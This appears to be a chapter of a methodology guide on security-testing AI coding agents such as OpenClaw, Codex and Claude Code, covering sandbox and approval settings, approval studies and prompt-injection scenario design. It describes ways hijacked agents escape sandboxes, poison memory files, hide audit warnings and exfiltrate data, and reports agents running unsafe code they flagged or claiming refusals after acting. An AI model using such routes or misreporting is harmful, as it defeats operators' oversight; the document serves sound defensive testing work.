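Codex runs commands in a sandbox by default, and most interactive Claude Code sessions start with a second model reviewing commands. OpenClaw does neither by default, because its developers assume that one person, or a team whose members trust each other, controls everything. A study of OpenClaw should therefore record which protections the tester added.

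### One trusted operator

OpenClaw supports one trust boundary per Gateway, the process that connects the agent to chat apps. Each boundary is meant for a single operator or a team whose members trust one another, and it doesn't protect team members from each other. For example, an unsandboxed agent with session tools can by default read the transcripts of every agent on the Gateway, including other users' conversations. OpenClaw's guidance is for people who don't trust each other to run separate Gateways, preferably under separate operating-system accounts or on separate machines.

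OpenClaw also assumes that the host and its configuration are trustworthy. It treats anyone who can change the files in its state folder as a trusted operator. It trusts plugins too. According to OpenClaw's *Tool and agent permissions*, they run in the same process as the Gateway, so a plugin that runs commands or reads private files is using privileges it was meant to have.

OpenClaw's security policy also puts out of scope attacks in which someone writes malicious text into a memory file that the agent later retrieves. The project treats anyone who can edit those files as a trusted operator. But the agent can edit them too, and a hostile web page may cause it to do so. A tester should include this attack even though the project wouldn't accept a report of it as a vulnerability.

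### What counts as a vulnerability

The project closes reports of prompt injection alone, of harm caused by a trusted plugin, and of attacks between users who share a Gateway. OpenClaw's developers wrote this policy because they were receiving so many reports, at times fifteen a day. They have still fixed many flaws that broke a stated boundary, including sandbox bypasses and mistakes in the approval process.

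OSV's *OpenClaw's gateway config mutation guard allowed unsafe model-driven config writes*, an entry in a public vulnerability database, describes a flaw in a tool that let the agent change OpenClaw's configuration. A guard was supposed to stop the model from changing sensitive settings, but its list of protected settings was out of date, so a hijacked model could change how OpenClaw ran commands or forwarded credentials. The report was accepted as a vulnerability because the guard was a boundary between the model and the operator.

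The tool can no longer write to the configuration. But the agent can request changes through another tool, and in a session with full access, OpenClaw makes permitted changes without requiring approval. An agent with an unrestricted shell may also be able to edit the configuration file directly. This would give an attacker the same result, though it probably wouldn't qualify as a vulnerability because it bypasses no guard.

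Not every advisory describes a flaw. GitLab's *OpenClaw plugin runtime command execution is part of trusted plugin boundary* (2026) lists an advisory that clarifies what trusted plugins may do. This is another reason to compare OpenClaw with Codex or Claude Code by attack outcomes, such as stolen files, rather than advisory counts.

### How OpenClaw handles a shell command

When the model asks to run a command, the first control is the tool policy. A tool profile sets which tools the agent starts with, and allow and deny lists change that set, with deny rules always taking precedence. As OpenClaw's *Sandbox vs tool policy vs elevated* explains, the policy matches tools by name and doesn't examine what a command does. Denying the file-editing tools therefore doesn't make an agent read-only if it still has a shell.

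OpenClaw then chooses whether to run the command on the Gateway's machine, in a sandbox, or on a paired device such as the user's Mac. The default setting, `auto`, uses the sandbox if one is active and the Gateway's machine otherwise. If the model specifies a sandbox when none exists, OpenClaw refuses the command.

The sandbox is still off by default, according to OpenClaw's *Exec tool*. OpenClaw describes its defaults as "conservative", but this refers to who can reach the Gateway and message the agent, not to what the agent's commands can do.

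OpenClaw's *Modes, scope, and backend* lists three sandbox modes. `off` runs commands on the host, `all` puts every session in a sandbox, and `non-main` does so for every session except the agent's main one. If a study reports only "sandbox on", the mode could be either `all` or `non-main`. In `non-main` mode, a hostile web page that the agent reads in its main session can still lead it to run commands on the host.

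The default sandbox is a Docker container. It has no network access, and its system files are read-only. It also can't see the agent's normal workspace unless the user allows it. Two kinds of settings weaken this isolation:

- **Shared folders.** A host folder that the user adds to the container is writable unless the user specifies otherwise. OpenClaw warns that sharing Docker's control socket effectively gives the sandbox control of the host.
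- **The browser.** The sandboxed browser runs in a separate container that needs a network connection, as OpenClaw's *Docker backend* notes. An agent whose shell is offline may therefore still be able to send data through a web page.

An administrator can also require a sandbox for sessions created by people with a particular role. OpenClaw then refuses to run commands if the sandbox can't start, and the agent can't switch to the host.

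### Approvals and elevated mode

Approvals control commands that run on a real machine. The user chooses one of five modes.

| Mode | Commands on the allowlist | Other commands |
|---|---|---|
| `deny` | Refused | Refused |
| `allowlist` | Run | Refused |
| `ask` | Run | A person decides |
| `auto` | Run | A second model allows them, denies them or asks a person |
| `full` (default) | Run | Run |

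The machine that runs the command also has approval settings, and OpenClaw normally applies whichever policy is stricter. A tester who changes only one may not get the intended mode. OpenClaw has a command that shows the combined policy.

In `auto` mode, the reviewer receives part of the conversation, including the agent's text and tool results. Like Codex's Auto-review, it therefore has more context than Claude Code's classifier but may also read hostile text. OpenClaw denies any command that contains text addressed to the reviewer. It asks a person if the review fails or times out, or after three denials in a row on the Gateway.

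The reviewer uses the agent's main model unless the user chooses another. A tester who compares two models in `auto` mode without choosing the same reviewer model for both therefore changes both the agent and its defence.

Unattended tests also need a check of what OpenClaw does when a command requires approval and nobody can answer. It now refuses the command by default, but an earlier version of its documentation listed the default as `full`, which lets the command run. A study from that time may therefore have recorded commands as subject to approval when OpenClaw would have run them without an answer.

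OpenClaw's *Exec approvals* describes approvals as a way to reduce accidents, not as a barrier between hostile users. Before running an approved command, OpenClaw checks that the program, and where possible the script, hasn't changed. But the command can still change any file it has access to. Allowlisting a general-purpose interpreter such as Python is especially risky, because the agent can use it to run almost any code. A setting that requires review when the agent passes code directly to an interpreter is off by default.

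Elevated mode lets a sandboxed agent run commands on the host. It works only if the user has enabled it for the person sending the request, and it can't override a tool denial or a sandbox required by an administrator. Approval rules can still apply, but with the default approval settings, a hijacked agent may be able to leave an ordinary sandbox by requesting elevated execution. Testers should turn elevated mode off or report that it was available.

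These controls work differently when OpenClaw uses another product's harness. With Codex, OpenClaw's `auto` mode typically selects the `workspace-write` sandbox and Auto-review, according to OpenClaw's guide to permission modes. With Claude Code, OpenClaw applies its own command policy but not its sandbox. In an earlier version of OpenClaw's *Exec approvals*, OpenClaw started Claude Code in `bypassPermissions` mode when approvals were off. It now starts Claude Code in default mode, so the two versions may behave differently under the same OpenClaw settings.

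### The security audit

OpenClaw has a command that audits its configuration. *Running the security audit* lists the main checks, including whether strangers can trigger the agent, the Gateway is exposed to a network, or other accounts on the machine can read its credentials. The audit also looks for contradictory settings, such as a detailed Docker configuration when the sandbox is off.

The standard audit reads settings and files without loading every plugin. OpenClaw's *Security CLI* describes a deeper version that also probes the running Gateway and includes security checks supplied by plugins. An automatic repair option restricts open group chats and tightens file permissions, but it doesn't turn on the sandbox or approvals.

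The audit can't measure how often the model follows planted instructions. It may also miss a valid setting that the user didn't intend. For example, it warns about the `full` approval mode but doesn't treat it as a flaw, because many operators choose it deliberately.

Users can suppress individual audit findings. OpenClaw keeps a notice that some findings are hidden and lists them in the audit's machine-readable output. The agent needs approval to change the suppressions through its shell unless commands run in `full` mode without prompts, which is the default. A hijacked agent could therefore hide warnings. Testers should save the machine-readable output, then use a harmless command to check that the sandbox blocks what it is supposed to.

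### NemoClaw

NemoClaw is NVIDIA's package for running OpenClaw inside a sandbox. According to NVIDIA's *Which Tool Automatically Configures Security Policies for a Persistent OpenClaw Deployment?* (2026), NemoClaw applies its restrictions when it creates the sandbox, before the agent's first action. It uses three Linux kernel features. Landlock limits which files a program can use, seccomp limits which requests it can make to the kernel, and network namespaces separate its network connections from the host's.

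By default, the agent can write only to `/sandbox` and `/tmp`. Its requests to the language model pass through OpenShell, the NVIDIA software that enforces the sandbox's policy. NVIDIA doesn't list removing OpenClaw's tools among the automatic settings, so the main change is to what those tools can access.

OpenShell also blocks connections to servers that aren't on an approved list and asks the operator whether to allow them. An approval lasts for the session. NVIDIA lists GitHub, Telegram, ClawHub and a package registry among the destinations allowed by default, so an attacker may still be able to steal data by having the agent post it to an approved service.

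The network settings have three tiers: Restricted, Balanced (the default) and Open. NVIDIA lists Telegram both as a default destination and as an addition in the Open tier, so testers should save the policy file rather than rely on the tier's name.

OpenClaw can also use OpenShell directly as a sandbox for its tools, as OpenClaw's *The trust boundary* explains. The Gateway and its plugins then remain outside the sandbox. If a study's setup is described only as "OpenClaw with OpenShell", readers can't tell which parts were confined.

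Testers who include other variants, such as SeClaw or ZeroClaw, need to record the same facts about each one, because a variant's name doesn't show which tools the agent has, what enforces its limits or which OpenClaw features it lacks.

### Blocking an attack or removing a tool

A hardened version can prevent an attack by blocking the harmful action or by removing a tool the attack needs. Either can reduce the attack success rate to zero, but they affect legitimate work differently, for example when a planted instruction tells the agent to run a script that sends a private file to an outside server and the user wants it to run the project's tests.

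| Configuration | The attacker's script | The user's tests |
|---|---|---|
| Shell on the host, no approvals | Runs and can send the file | Run |
| Shell in an offline sandbox | Runs but can't send the file | Run if they don't need the network |
| Approval required for each command | Runs only if the reviewer allows it | Run only if the reviewer allows them |
| No shell | Can't run | Can't run |

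If an attack needs a shell, an agent without one hasn't shown that it can recognise or resist the attack. Such an agent may still be the right choice for only answering messages, but it isn't a useful coding agent. Testers should pair each attack with a legitimate task that needs the same tool, and record whether the model tried the harmful action, whether a control blocked it, and whether the tool was missing.

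### Penetration tests of two agent systems

*Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues, 2026) reports two tests that IBM researchers carried out on proprietary products in 2025. The researchers reviewed OpenClaw's design separately, so their successful attacks aren't evidence of successful attacks on OpenClaw.

The first product helped developers fix problems reported on GitHub. The team received its source code and a diagram of its infrastructure, and attacked a copy isolated from the live service. They considered two kinds of attacker, one who could only post issues and one who could also change a repository's code.

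An attacker who could only post issues could mislead the assistant with false error reports. When a report contradicted the code, the assistant often accepted the report and recommended changes to match it. The attacker could also include instructions that were invisible on the normal GitHub page but present in the text the assistant read, so a developer might approve the issue for processing without seeing them.

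The assistant could run only approved commands, but some of these had little-known features that could start other programs, which let the researchers run their own code. The assistant's container also had access to internal cloud storage holding copies of other repositories. A single malicious issue could therefore expose data from unrelated projects.

The second product let users build and publish their own agents. The researchers asked an agent to write code that would give them remote access to its container. The model identified the code as potentially unsafe but wrote and ran it anyway. A debugging feature also let users run code without going through the model. The container had unrestricted outbound network access and contained information about internal systems. Some files remained available in later sessions.

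The developers had relied on user approval, lists of permitted commands and security systems built for ordinary cloud applications. Eykholt and colleagues recommend sandboxing, access rules that depend on the task, checks on inputs and outputs, and detailed logs. Their tests show that these attack routes existed, but the researchers don't report success rates. The results come from only two products, so they don't show how common such flaws are.

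### OpenClaw's defences in the IBM review

The team's review of OpenClaw used its code from February 2026. This table combines some of the rows in their list of defences.

| Component | Access control | Isolation | Security analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway | Limits on network exposure | None listed | None listed |
| Control interface and paired devices | Pairing | None listed | None listed |
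| Direct messages | Pairing | Separate sessions | None listed |
| Group chats | Sender allowlist | Sandbox for public sessions | None listed |
| Tools | Allowlist | Container | Formal verification |
| File system | Limits on shared folders | Container | Formal verification |
| Sessions, browsers and networking | None listed | Container | Formal verification |
| Plugins | Allowlist | None listed | None listed |
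| Skills | None listed | None listed | VirusTotal scan |
| Authorisation | None listed | None listed | Formal verification |
| Configuration | None listed | None listed | Rule-based audit |

The table lists defences that existed, whether or not they were on by default. For example, containers appear in five of the original rows, although OpenClaw's main session ran outside a sandbox unless the user changed the settings. Formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to check a design, appears in six, but its repository had been taken down and the researchers couldn't establish what the work covered.

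Eykholt and colleagues also warn that OpenClaw's many overlapping allowlists are hard to configure correctly. They are most concerned that an unsandboxed agent can change its own code and settings. They describe how a prompt injection could use this to turn off defences one by one, but they present it as a theoretical risk and don't report testing it. A tester could check for such changes by comparing OpenClaw's program files and configuration before and after each run.

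### A minimal and a hardened configuration

The minimal configuration below mainly limits who can contact the agent, following the "secure baseline" in OpenClaw's *Hardened baselines*. The configuration in the other column follows the "hardened baseline" on the same page. It also turns on the sandbox and stops the agent from messaging other chats, because OpenClaw's example does neither.

| Setting | Minimal | Hardened |
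|---|---|---|
| Gateway | Local connections only, with a token | Local connections only, with a token |
| Direct messages | Pairing required | Pairing required, separate session for each sender |
| Group chats | Agent responds only when mentioned | Agent responds only when mentioned |
| Tool profile | Default | `messaging` |
| Shell and file tools | Available | Denied |
| Command approvals | `full`, without prompts | Commands denied |
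| Elevated mode | Not set | Off |
| Access to sessions | Every agent on the Gateway | The agent's own sessions |
| Messages to other chats | Allowed | Blocked |
| Sandbox | Off | Docker for every session, offline, with a read-only workspace |

In the earlier example of a repository that tries to steal credentials, the minimal configuration lets the agent read the credentials and send them without anyone's approval, so the main defence is the model's judgement. With the hardened configuration, the agent can't open the repository with its file tools or shell, so it can't summarise the code.

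To compare OpenClaw fairly with Codex or Claude Code on programming tasks, a tester could keep the hardened configuration's sandbox but allow the shell and file tools inside it. The agent would also need write access to a disposable copy of the project. The developer's credentials should stay outside the sandbox, and the browser tool should stay off unless the task requires it.

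## Choosing which configurations to test

The three products' settings can be combined in so many ways that few laboratories can run every attack in every combination. A study should test at least four settings for each product, because researchers can use each one to answer a different question.

| Setting | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| The shipped default | How much protection does someone get who changes nothing? |
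| The setting most users run | How much protection do typical users have? |
| The strongest practical setting | How much protection can a careful user get and still finish their work? |
| No product defences | How often do the attacks succeed when only the model resists them? |

Results for one setting may not apply to others. A product that stops every attack in its strongest setting may still leave typical users at risk if few people use that setting. Testing without defences provides a baseline. If an attack fails even then, its failure in other settings is not evidence that the defences work.

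### Why official defaults are not equal protection

Testing the products in their official defaults compares them under different defences, because Codex's default includes a sandbox, Claude Code's relies on a second model, and OpenClaw's has neither.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) found similar differences among six coding agents before Claude Code switched to auto mode. Codex, OpenCode and Cursor let their file tools change project files without asking the user, while Claude Code, Gemini CLI and VS Code's Copilot asked first. Codex and Cursor ran shell commands in a sandbox by default. Claude Code, Gemini CLI and Copilot offered a sandbox as an option, and OpenCode had none.

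The researchers also gave four agents 112 simple file tasks, using a script that approved every request.

| Agent | Tasks completed | Average requests to the user per task |
|---|---|---|
| Codex 0.101.0 | 100% | 0.4 |
| Claude Code 2.1.45 | 98% | 0.9 |
| Copilot CLI 0.0.411 | 96% | 1.3 |
| Gemini CLI 0.29.0 | 75% | 2.2 |

The more a default relies on approval requests, the more its protection depends on the person answering them. If that person approves everything, Claude Code's prompts add no protection, but the Codex sandbox still confines every command except those approved to run outside it.

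### What people run

The most detailed usage figures come from Anthropic, which published them in August 2026 to support making auto mode the default. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started in `bypassPermissions` mode. Pwn2Own excluded such modes, so its results don't cover those sessions. Users approved 97% of permission prompts but rejected 39% of the plans Claude Code showed them.

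Many users had also reduced the number of prompts. As of June, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that allowed some shell commands. Anthropic reports that 5% allowed any shell command and another 43% allowed an interpreter such as Python, which in practice is about as permissive. It doesn't say whether these are shares of all active users or only of those with rules. 62% of users had used `bypassPermissions` or told Claude Code to stop asking about a shell command.

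UpGuard (2026), a security company, found smaller shares in 18,470 Claude Code settings files on GitHub. Of these files, 14.5% let any Python script run without a prompt, and 22.2% allowed the file-deletion command with any arguments. Only 1.1% contained a deny rule. Each file covers one project, and developers usually keep such files out of shared repositories, so the sample may not represent Claude Code users in general.

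Experience doesn't seem to make people stricter about approvals. The Decoder reports that new users let Claude Code approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, and that experienced users give it more freedom.

All these figures are from before the default changed on 14 August. Auto mode may now be the most common setting, and it ignores the broadest allow rules. But Anthropic kept users' existing choices, so some people probably still start in `bypassPermissions`.

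OpenAI has published less about Codex users. Trębacz and colleagues also report that some users switch to Full Access to avoid approval requests, but they don't say how many. By April 2026, Auto-review accounted for most of the Codex desktop app's token usage within OpenAI. Outside users may choose differently, since OpenAI's published settings for its own staff don't offer Full Access.

Sandbox use appears to be limited. *SideKernel* (Prasakis, 2026) surveyed 80 people, 68 of whom used coding agents. Of those 68, 26 (38.2%) were running their agents in a sandbox, seven had stopped doing so and 35 (51.5%) never had. Prasakis recruited respondents through personal contacts, a startup community and university forums, and treats the results as anecdotal. A third of the sample worked in security, so sandboxes may be less common among other users. However, some Codex users may not have counted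 the sandbox that Codex turns on by default.

None of these sources measures which settings OpenClaw users choose. Until someone does, its default is a reasonable guess.

### Reports of damage

Zhong and colleagues also reviewed 290 public reports of agents misusing files, dated from February 2024 to March 2026 and covering 13 products. Of these, 158 involved confirmed harm, 49 demonstrated an attack, and 83 described a weakness. The reported problems often had several causes.

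| Contributing cause | Reports |
|---|---|
| The user had turned on automatic approval | 80 |
| A sandbox blocked legitimate work or left files inside it exposed | 41 |
| The approval prompt didn't show what the command would do | 31 |
| The agent followed planted instructions | 21 |

Automatic approval contributed to more than a quarter of the reported incidents, so a study that leaves it out would miss a setting in which people have lost data. But the reports can't show how risky the setting is, because nobody knows how many sessions used it without trouble. For the same reason, the 97 reports about Claude Code and 61 about Codex don't show which is safer.

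### Four settings for each product

The table shows what this evidence implies for current versions. The second row is a guess where no usage figures exist, and a tester should say so.

| Setting | Claude Code | Codex | OpenClaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shipped default | Auto mode, sandbox off | `workspace-write`, `on-request`, network off | `full` approvals, sandbox off |
| Most users run | Auto mode, with `bypassPermissions` as a second case | The default, with Auto-review and Full Access as further cases | The default |
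| Strongest practical | Auto mode inside a container that can reach only a few servers | A permission profile that hides credentials, with Auto-review and the network off | Shell and file tools in an offline sandbox, elevated mode off |
| No product defences | `bypassPermissions`, sandbox off | `danger-full-access`, `never` | The default |

OpenClaw's default configuration is the entry in three of the four rows, so a tester may need only two configurations for OpenClaw. "No product defences" is only approximately true of that default, which still limits who can message the agent, and of Claude Code's `bypassPermissions` mode, which still has a few checks.

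Testers need to define "practical" before testing begins. They could require, for instance, that the agent complete at least 90% of the legitimate tasks it completes without defences. The tasks also have to include work that strict settings tend to disrupt. If every task is a small edit to one file, even a very strict sandbox will seem to cause no problems. Among the 33 current and former sandbox users in Prasakis's survey, eight had trouble with networking, eight with setting up their tools again and seven with sharing files. Zhong and colleagues found reports of sandboxes blocking test suites, project builds and access to graphics processors.

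Each run should start from a known state. *Shall We Approve?*, which compared approval systems, began every run with an empty configuration folder and turned off automatic memory, built-in skills and MCP servers. This keeps leftover settings out of the test, but it also removes the allow rules that many people use. To represent those users, the tester has to add typical rules and publish them.

### The study of 1,053 testers

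Claude Code's Manual mode and Codex's default rely on a person's decisions, so their protection depends on how well people review requests. Anthropic measured how well people do this in a controlled study.

A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers to write code in an environment built for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. The command never ran. Anthropic then checked whether auto mode would have blocked the same commands.

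The testers blocked 143 commands (13.6%) and auto mode blocked 937 (89.0%). Anthropic also reports that auto mode blocked 800 commands that the testers approved, and that the testers blocked six that auto mode allowed. The other two cells can be calculated by subtraction.

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Person approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
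| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Requiring approval from both a person and auto mode would have blocked 943 commands, or 89.6%, only 0.6 percentage points more than auto mode alone. People caught 14.6% of the commands that auto mode blocked but only 5.2% of those it allowed (6 of 116), which suggests that some commands were hard for both to catch.

The share of dangerous commands that testers blocked also fell during sessions, from about 17% early on to about 5% after at least 50 prompts. Auto mode's rate didn't change. Fatigue is a likely explanation, but Anthropic doesn't say whether the vendor timed the dangerous commands at random. The testers who reached 50 prompts may have been the ones who approved things fastest.

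The gap between 13.6% and 89.0% is far too large to be chance. Several features of the study still limit what it shows about everyday use:

- Anthropic sells the product and published the study to support a change to it.
- The testers worked on an artificial codebase and had no files of their own to lose, so they may have been less careful than at work.
- Each session contained one planted command. The study therefore doesn't show how people respond to an agent that keeps trying, or whether they become more careful after seeing one dangerous request.
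- The commands were clearly dangerous. Auto mode did much worse on the ambiguous requests that Ji and colleagues wrote.
- Anthropic doesn't report how often the testers or auto mode blocked harmless commands in this study, so it measures only one kind of error.

People performed much better in a different experiment. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) had people from outside the software industry supervise an assistant through a simulated day. One group of 34 participants approved or denied each of 18 actions, of which 11 were necessary for the day's tasks and 7 went beyond what the user had asked for. They blocked about 60% of the unrequested actions and approved 94.1% of the necessary ones.

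Yan's participants read plain descriptions instead of shell commands, made only 18 decisions, and faced unrequested actions far more often than a developer would. Some of those actions were mild. The group approved an unnecessary call to the airport 88.2% of the time, but a public post about the user's travels only 20.6% of the time. The rate at which people catch dangerous actions depends on what the prompt shows, how many prompts came before it and how serious the action looks, so the two studies don't give a single rate.

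Developers' own accounts only partly agree with this. In a survey reported in *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026), 47.7% of 107 software practitioners said they read permission requests carefully, 20.6% said they approved by default, and 33.6% said they had become less careful over time. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) reports that 64% of 203 surveyed developers often approved at least one type of action without close review. The share was still 61% among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, so a tester can't assume that developers who review code carefully also review actions carefully before approving them.

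### Harm in flagged sessions

Anthropic also compared manual approval with auto mode in real sessions from May and June 2026. It used sessions that its safety pipeline had flagged for review, from accounts that had agreed to the use of their data. A model graded each session from 0 to 10 on the severity of any harm, and again from 0 to 10 on how explicitly the user had requested the action. A severity of 7 meant damage such as deleting rows from a live database.

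Among flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained harm of severity 7 or higher that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Manual approval also did worse at every other severity level Anthropic tested.

These percentages aren't rates of harm per session, because the denominator includes only flagged sessions. Suppose the two modes are equally safe and the pipeline flags every harmful session, but it also flags more harmless sessions in auto mode, perhaps because blocked actions trigger flags. Auto mode would then have a lower percentage despite being no safer.

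| | Manual approval | Auto mode |
|---|---|---|
| All sessions | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Sessions with serious unrequested harm | 20 | 20 |
| Sessions the pipeline flagged | 318 | 833 |
| Harmful share of flagged sessions | 6.3% | 2.4% |

The example reproduces Anthropic's percentages with no difference in safety between the modes. A different flagging pattern could also hide a larger advantage for auto mode. Anthropic doesn't say what makes the pipeline flag a session, how many sessions it graded or what share of each mode's sessions it flagged, so readers can't correct for differences in flagging.

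The users weren't comparable either, because auto mode was not yet available to everyone and those who chose it may have had different tasks, models or habits. Anthropic doesn't report a human check of the model's grades, or say whether the manual group included people whose allow rules had already removed most prompts. The comparison is consistent with the controlled study but is much weaker evidence that auto mode prevents harm.

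### Representing human approval in an unattended test

An automated test needs something to answer approval requests in the user's place. A script can approve every request, deny every request, or approve requests at a rate measured in studies of human users.

Suppose a tester runs 100 attacks, and in 40 of them the agent asks permission for one dangerous action. The tester also runs 50 legitimate tasks. Of these, 20 need one approval and fail without it, and the agent completes the other 30.

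| Stand-in for the user | Dangerous requests approved | Harmless requests approved | ASR | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always approve | 100% | 100% | 40% | 100% |
| Always deny | 0% | 0% | 0% | 60% |
| Rates from Anthropic | 86.4% | 97% | 34.6% | 98.8% |
| Rates from Yan | 40.3% | 94.1% | 16.1% | 97.6% |

The ASR ranges from 0% to 40% across the rows, although the product and the attacks are the same in each. Always approving represents a user who clicks through every prompt, while always denying shows what the product does when nobody can answer, as in an unattended job. A study should run both, add at least one measured approval rate, and name the source of that rate.

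The measured case needs separate rates for dangerous and harmless requests, because Anthropic's 97% figure covers all prompts in ordinary use, most of which were probably harmless. Applying it to the dangerous requests too would raise the ASR in the third row from 34.6% to 38.8%.

Repeated requests make it more likely that a person will approve a dangerous one. If a person approves each dangerous request with probability *a*, and the agent asks *n* times, the chance of at least one approval is 1 − (1 − *a*)ⁿ. With Yan's rate of 40.3%, three requests raise it to 78.7%. Utility also falls when a task needs many approvals. If the person approves each request with probability 97% and any refusal ends the task, a task that needs ten approvals succeeds 73.7% of the time.

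Both calculations treat each decision as independent, but one person answers all the requests in a session, and some people approve nearly everything. A more realistic simulation would assign each run a type of user, such as one who always approves or one who reads carefully, and make that user less attentive as requests accumulate.

The wording of the reply may also influence the agent. *Don't Leave the Task Unfinished* (2026) varies this in its experiments on agents that overstep their limits. Its simulated user may stay silent, tell the agent to continue, express trust in it, or ask whether it is confident about what it just did. A tester should use the same text for every product and publish it.

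Scripts that answer approval prompts should approve one action at a time. Zhong and colleagues had their script choose "don't ask again" whenever it could in their 112 file tasks, because they wanted to count each distinct prompt once. In a security test, that answer would create an allow rule, so a later attack in the same session might run without an approval prompt.

The log should also record when an outcome depended on the stand-in for the user. Zhong and colleagues gave agents 11 tasks in which a routine command secretly damaged files. Claude Code caused the damage in ten. Codex's sandbox blocked commands, and Codex then asked to run them outside the sandbox. The researchers scored these runs as "asked user" rather than as successes, because the prompt showed the command without its hidden effects and a real user might well have approved it.

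## Choosing attack scenarios and checking that they work

After choosing the configurations, a tester needs attacks to run against them. A badly built attack can succeed or fail for reasons unrelated to the product's security, and the tester can't detect the mistake from the resulting ASR.

### What a valid scenario needs

A valid scenario has a task that a real user might give, hostile content that the agent will encounter while doing it, and an attacker's goal. The tester must be able to check whether the attacker's goal was achieved from the final state of the files and accounts. The agent must still be able to complete the user's task.

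For example, a user asks for a comparison of three suppliers' quotes, and one quote contains an instruction to add a rule to AGENTS.md. The agent has to open that quote to make the comparison. Afterwards, the tester checks whether AGENTS.md contains the rule and whether the comparison gives the right prices.

| Missing part | What can go wrong | Effect on the ASR |
|---|---|---|
| Realistic task | The "attack" is something the user asked for or the sender may legitimately decide | Too high |
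| Hostile content on the agent's path | The agent never reads it | Too low |
| Goal checkable from the final state | The scorer mistakes normal work for an attack, or trusts the agent's claim that it refused | Too high or too low |
| Completable task | The agent gives up before it meets the attack | Too low, and utility is too low as well |

Whether an attack scenario is realistic depends partly on who wrote the hostile content. *MetaPI* (Wang, Xiang and colleagues, 2026), a toolkit that turns ordinary agent benchmarks into injection tests, counts an outcome as an attack only if it exceeds the writer's authority. A job applicant's CV may describe the applicant's skills, but it may not tell the recruiter's agent to hire the applicant. A supplier may change the amount on its own bill, so a benchmark that counts the new amount as a successful attack penalises the agent for reading the bill correctly.

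Delivery failures are easy to miss. *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation* (Shaw, 2026) audited a benchmark whose software had silently dropped 39 of its 43 attacks, though each scenario still ran and counted as an attack. If an agent follows 40% of the attacks it reads, but 30 of 100 never reach it, the tester will report an attack success rate (ASR) of 28% instead of 40%.

The same attack may also reach the model in one product but not in another. Codex's default web search uses OpenAI's index, which won't contain a page the tester has just made. Claude Code has a "bare" mode that Anthropic recommends for scripted runs and plans to make the default for them. This mode doesn't automatically load CLAUDE.md, saved memory or skills, so an attack planted in any of them would probably fail without the model having resisted it. By default, scripted Codex won't run outside a Git repository,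 so a scenario in an ordinary folder may never start.

The scorer has to check what the agent did, not just which tool it used. In the benchmark Shaw audited, any use of a tool the attacker wanted counted as a success, even when the user's own task required that tool. This rule gave an ASR of 21.7% over 258 recorded attack runs. When Shaw checked the details of each call in the same runs, the ASR was 1.2%.

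The agent's final message isn't reliable evidence of whether an attack worked either. In the one attack that succeeded against an undefended GPT-5.6 Terra, the agent told the user only that the task was complete. Some agents also carry out a harmful action and then say they refuse to do it.

If the legitimate task is impossible, a tester may blame the defence or the model for the failure. Shaw found tasks that referred to files missing from the test environment. An earlier report had concluded that Gemma 4 12B couldn't use tools, but the model completed all ten simple tool tasks in a corrected environment. Another model failed all ten, and Shaw describes its security as unmeasurable rather than good.

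These errors can combine. Llama 3.1 8B had an attack success rate of 62.8% on the audited benchmark. After Shaw's corrections, the rate fell to 0%, although the model had read the hostile content in 41 of 43 attacks. Shaw cautions that this result doesn't show that the model is safe, because the attacks were fixed in advance.

A tester can catch most of these mistakes with three trial runs per scenario:

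- An agent does the task with the hostile content removed, which shows that the task is possible.
- A script carries out the attacker's goal, which shows that the scorer detects it.
- A script does only the legitimate task, which shows that the scorer doesn't raise a false alarm.

The logs of the real runs then have to show whether each product's agent read the hostile content.

### AutoRedClaw

*AutoRedClaw* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) automatically builds scenarios for OpenClaw and similar agents. A language model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, writes the user's task, the attack, the success conditions, and the files and working web pages the scenario needs. The attacks involve five kinds of persistent state: AGENTS.md, MEMORY.md, USER.md (a profile of the user), SOUL.md (the agent's persona and limits) and installed skills.

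The researchers test two stages of an attack separately. A poisoning case starts with clean files and tests whether a web page, email or document can get the agent to save a malicious instruction or install a malicious skill. A triggering case starts with the malicious text already in place and tests whether the agent acts on it during a later task. In both, the attacker can't send the agent messages as the user. Li and colleagues criticise earlier work that allowed this, because an agent that edits its settings at its user's request has done nothing wrong.

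Testing the stages of an attack separately shows where a defence works, but doesn't give the success rate of a complete attack. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 in OpenClaw, poisoning succeeded in 62.0% of cases and triggering in 69.3%. The product of these rates, 43%, isn't a sound estimate of the complete attack's success rate because the two stages use different cases. An instruction that looks harmless enough for the agent to save might be too vague to cause damage later. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) recommends reporting the complete attack's success rate alongside any single-stage rate, which requires following the same attack through both sessions.

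AutoRedClaw applies four checks before it keeps a case:

1. **Success condition.** The case must specify an observable result, such as particular text in a particular file, that the software can check.
2. **Reachability.** The agent must be able to meet the attack while doing the user's task. The researchers apply this mainly to poisoning, since most harnesses load the poisoned files automatically.
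3. **Initial state.** The success condition must not already be true before the agent starts. Otherwise an attack that aims to delete a file would "succeed" if the file had never existed.
4. **Trial run.** The attack must succeed against OpenClaw running DeepSeek V4 Pro.

After 1,500 generated samples, 20.1% of poisoning cases and 46.1% of triggering cases had qualified, and each successful case cost at most $0.10.

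Li and colleagues run a trial they call a "task feasibility check", which, as they describe it, requires only the attack to succeed. The generator must write a solvable user task, but no trial confirms that an agent can complete it. Some of the lost utility in the results may therefore come from impossible tasks.

The trial run also selects attacks that work on OpenClaw, though they don't always work again. In the final benchmark on OpenClaw with DeepSeek V4 Pro, the combination used for selection, the attacks succeeded in 81.3% of poisoning cases and 90.7% of triggering cases.

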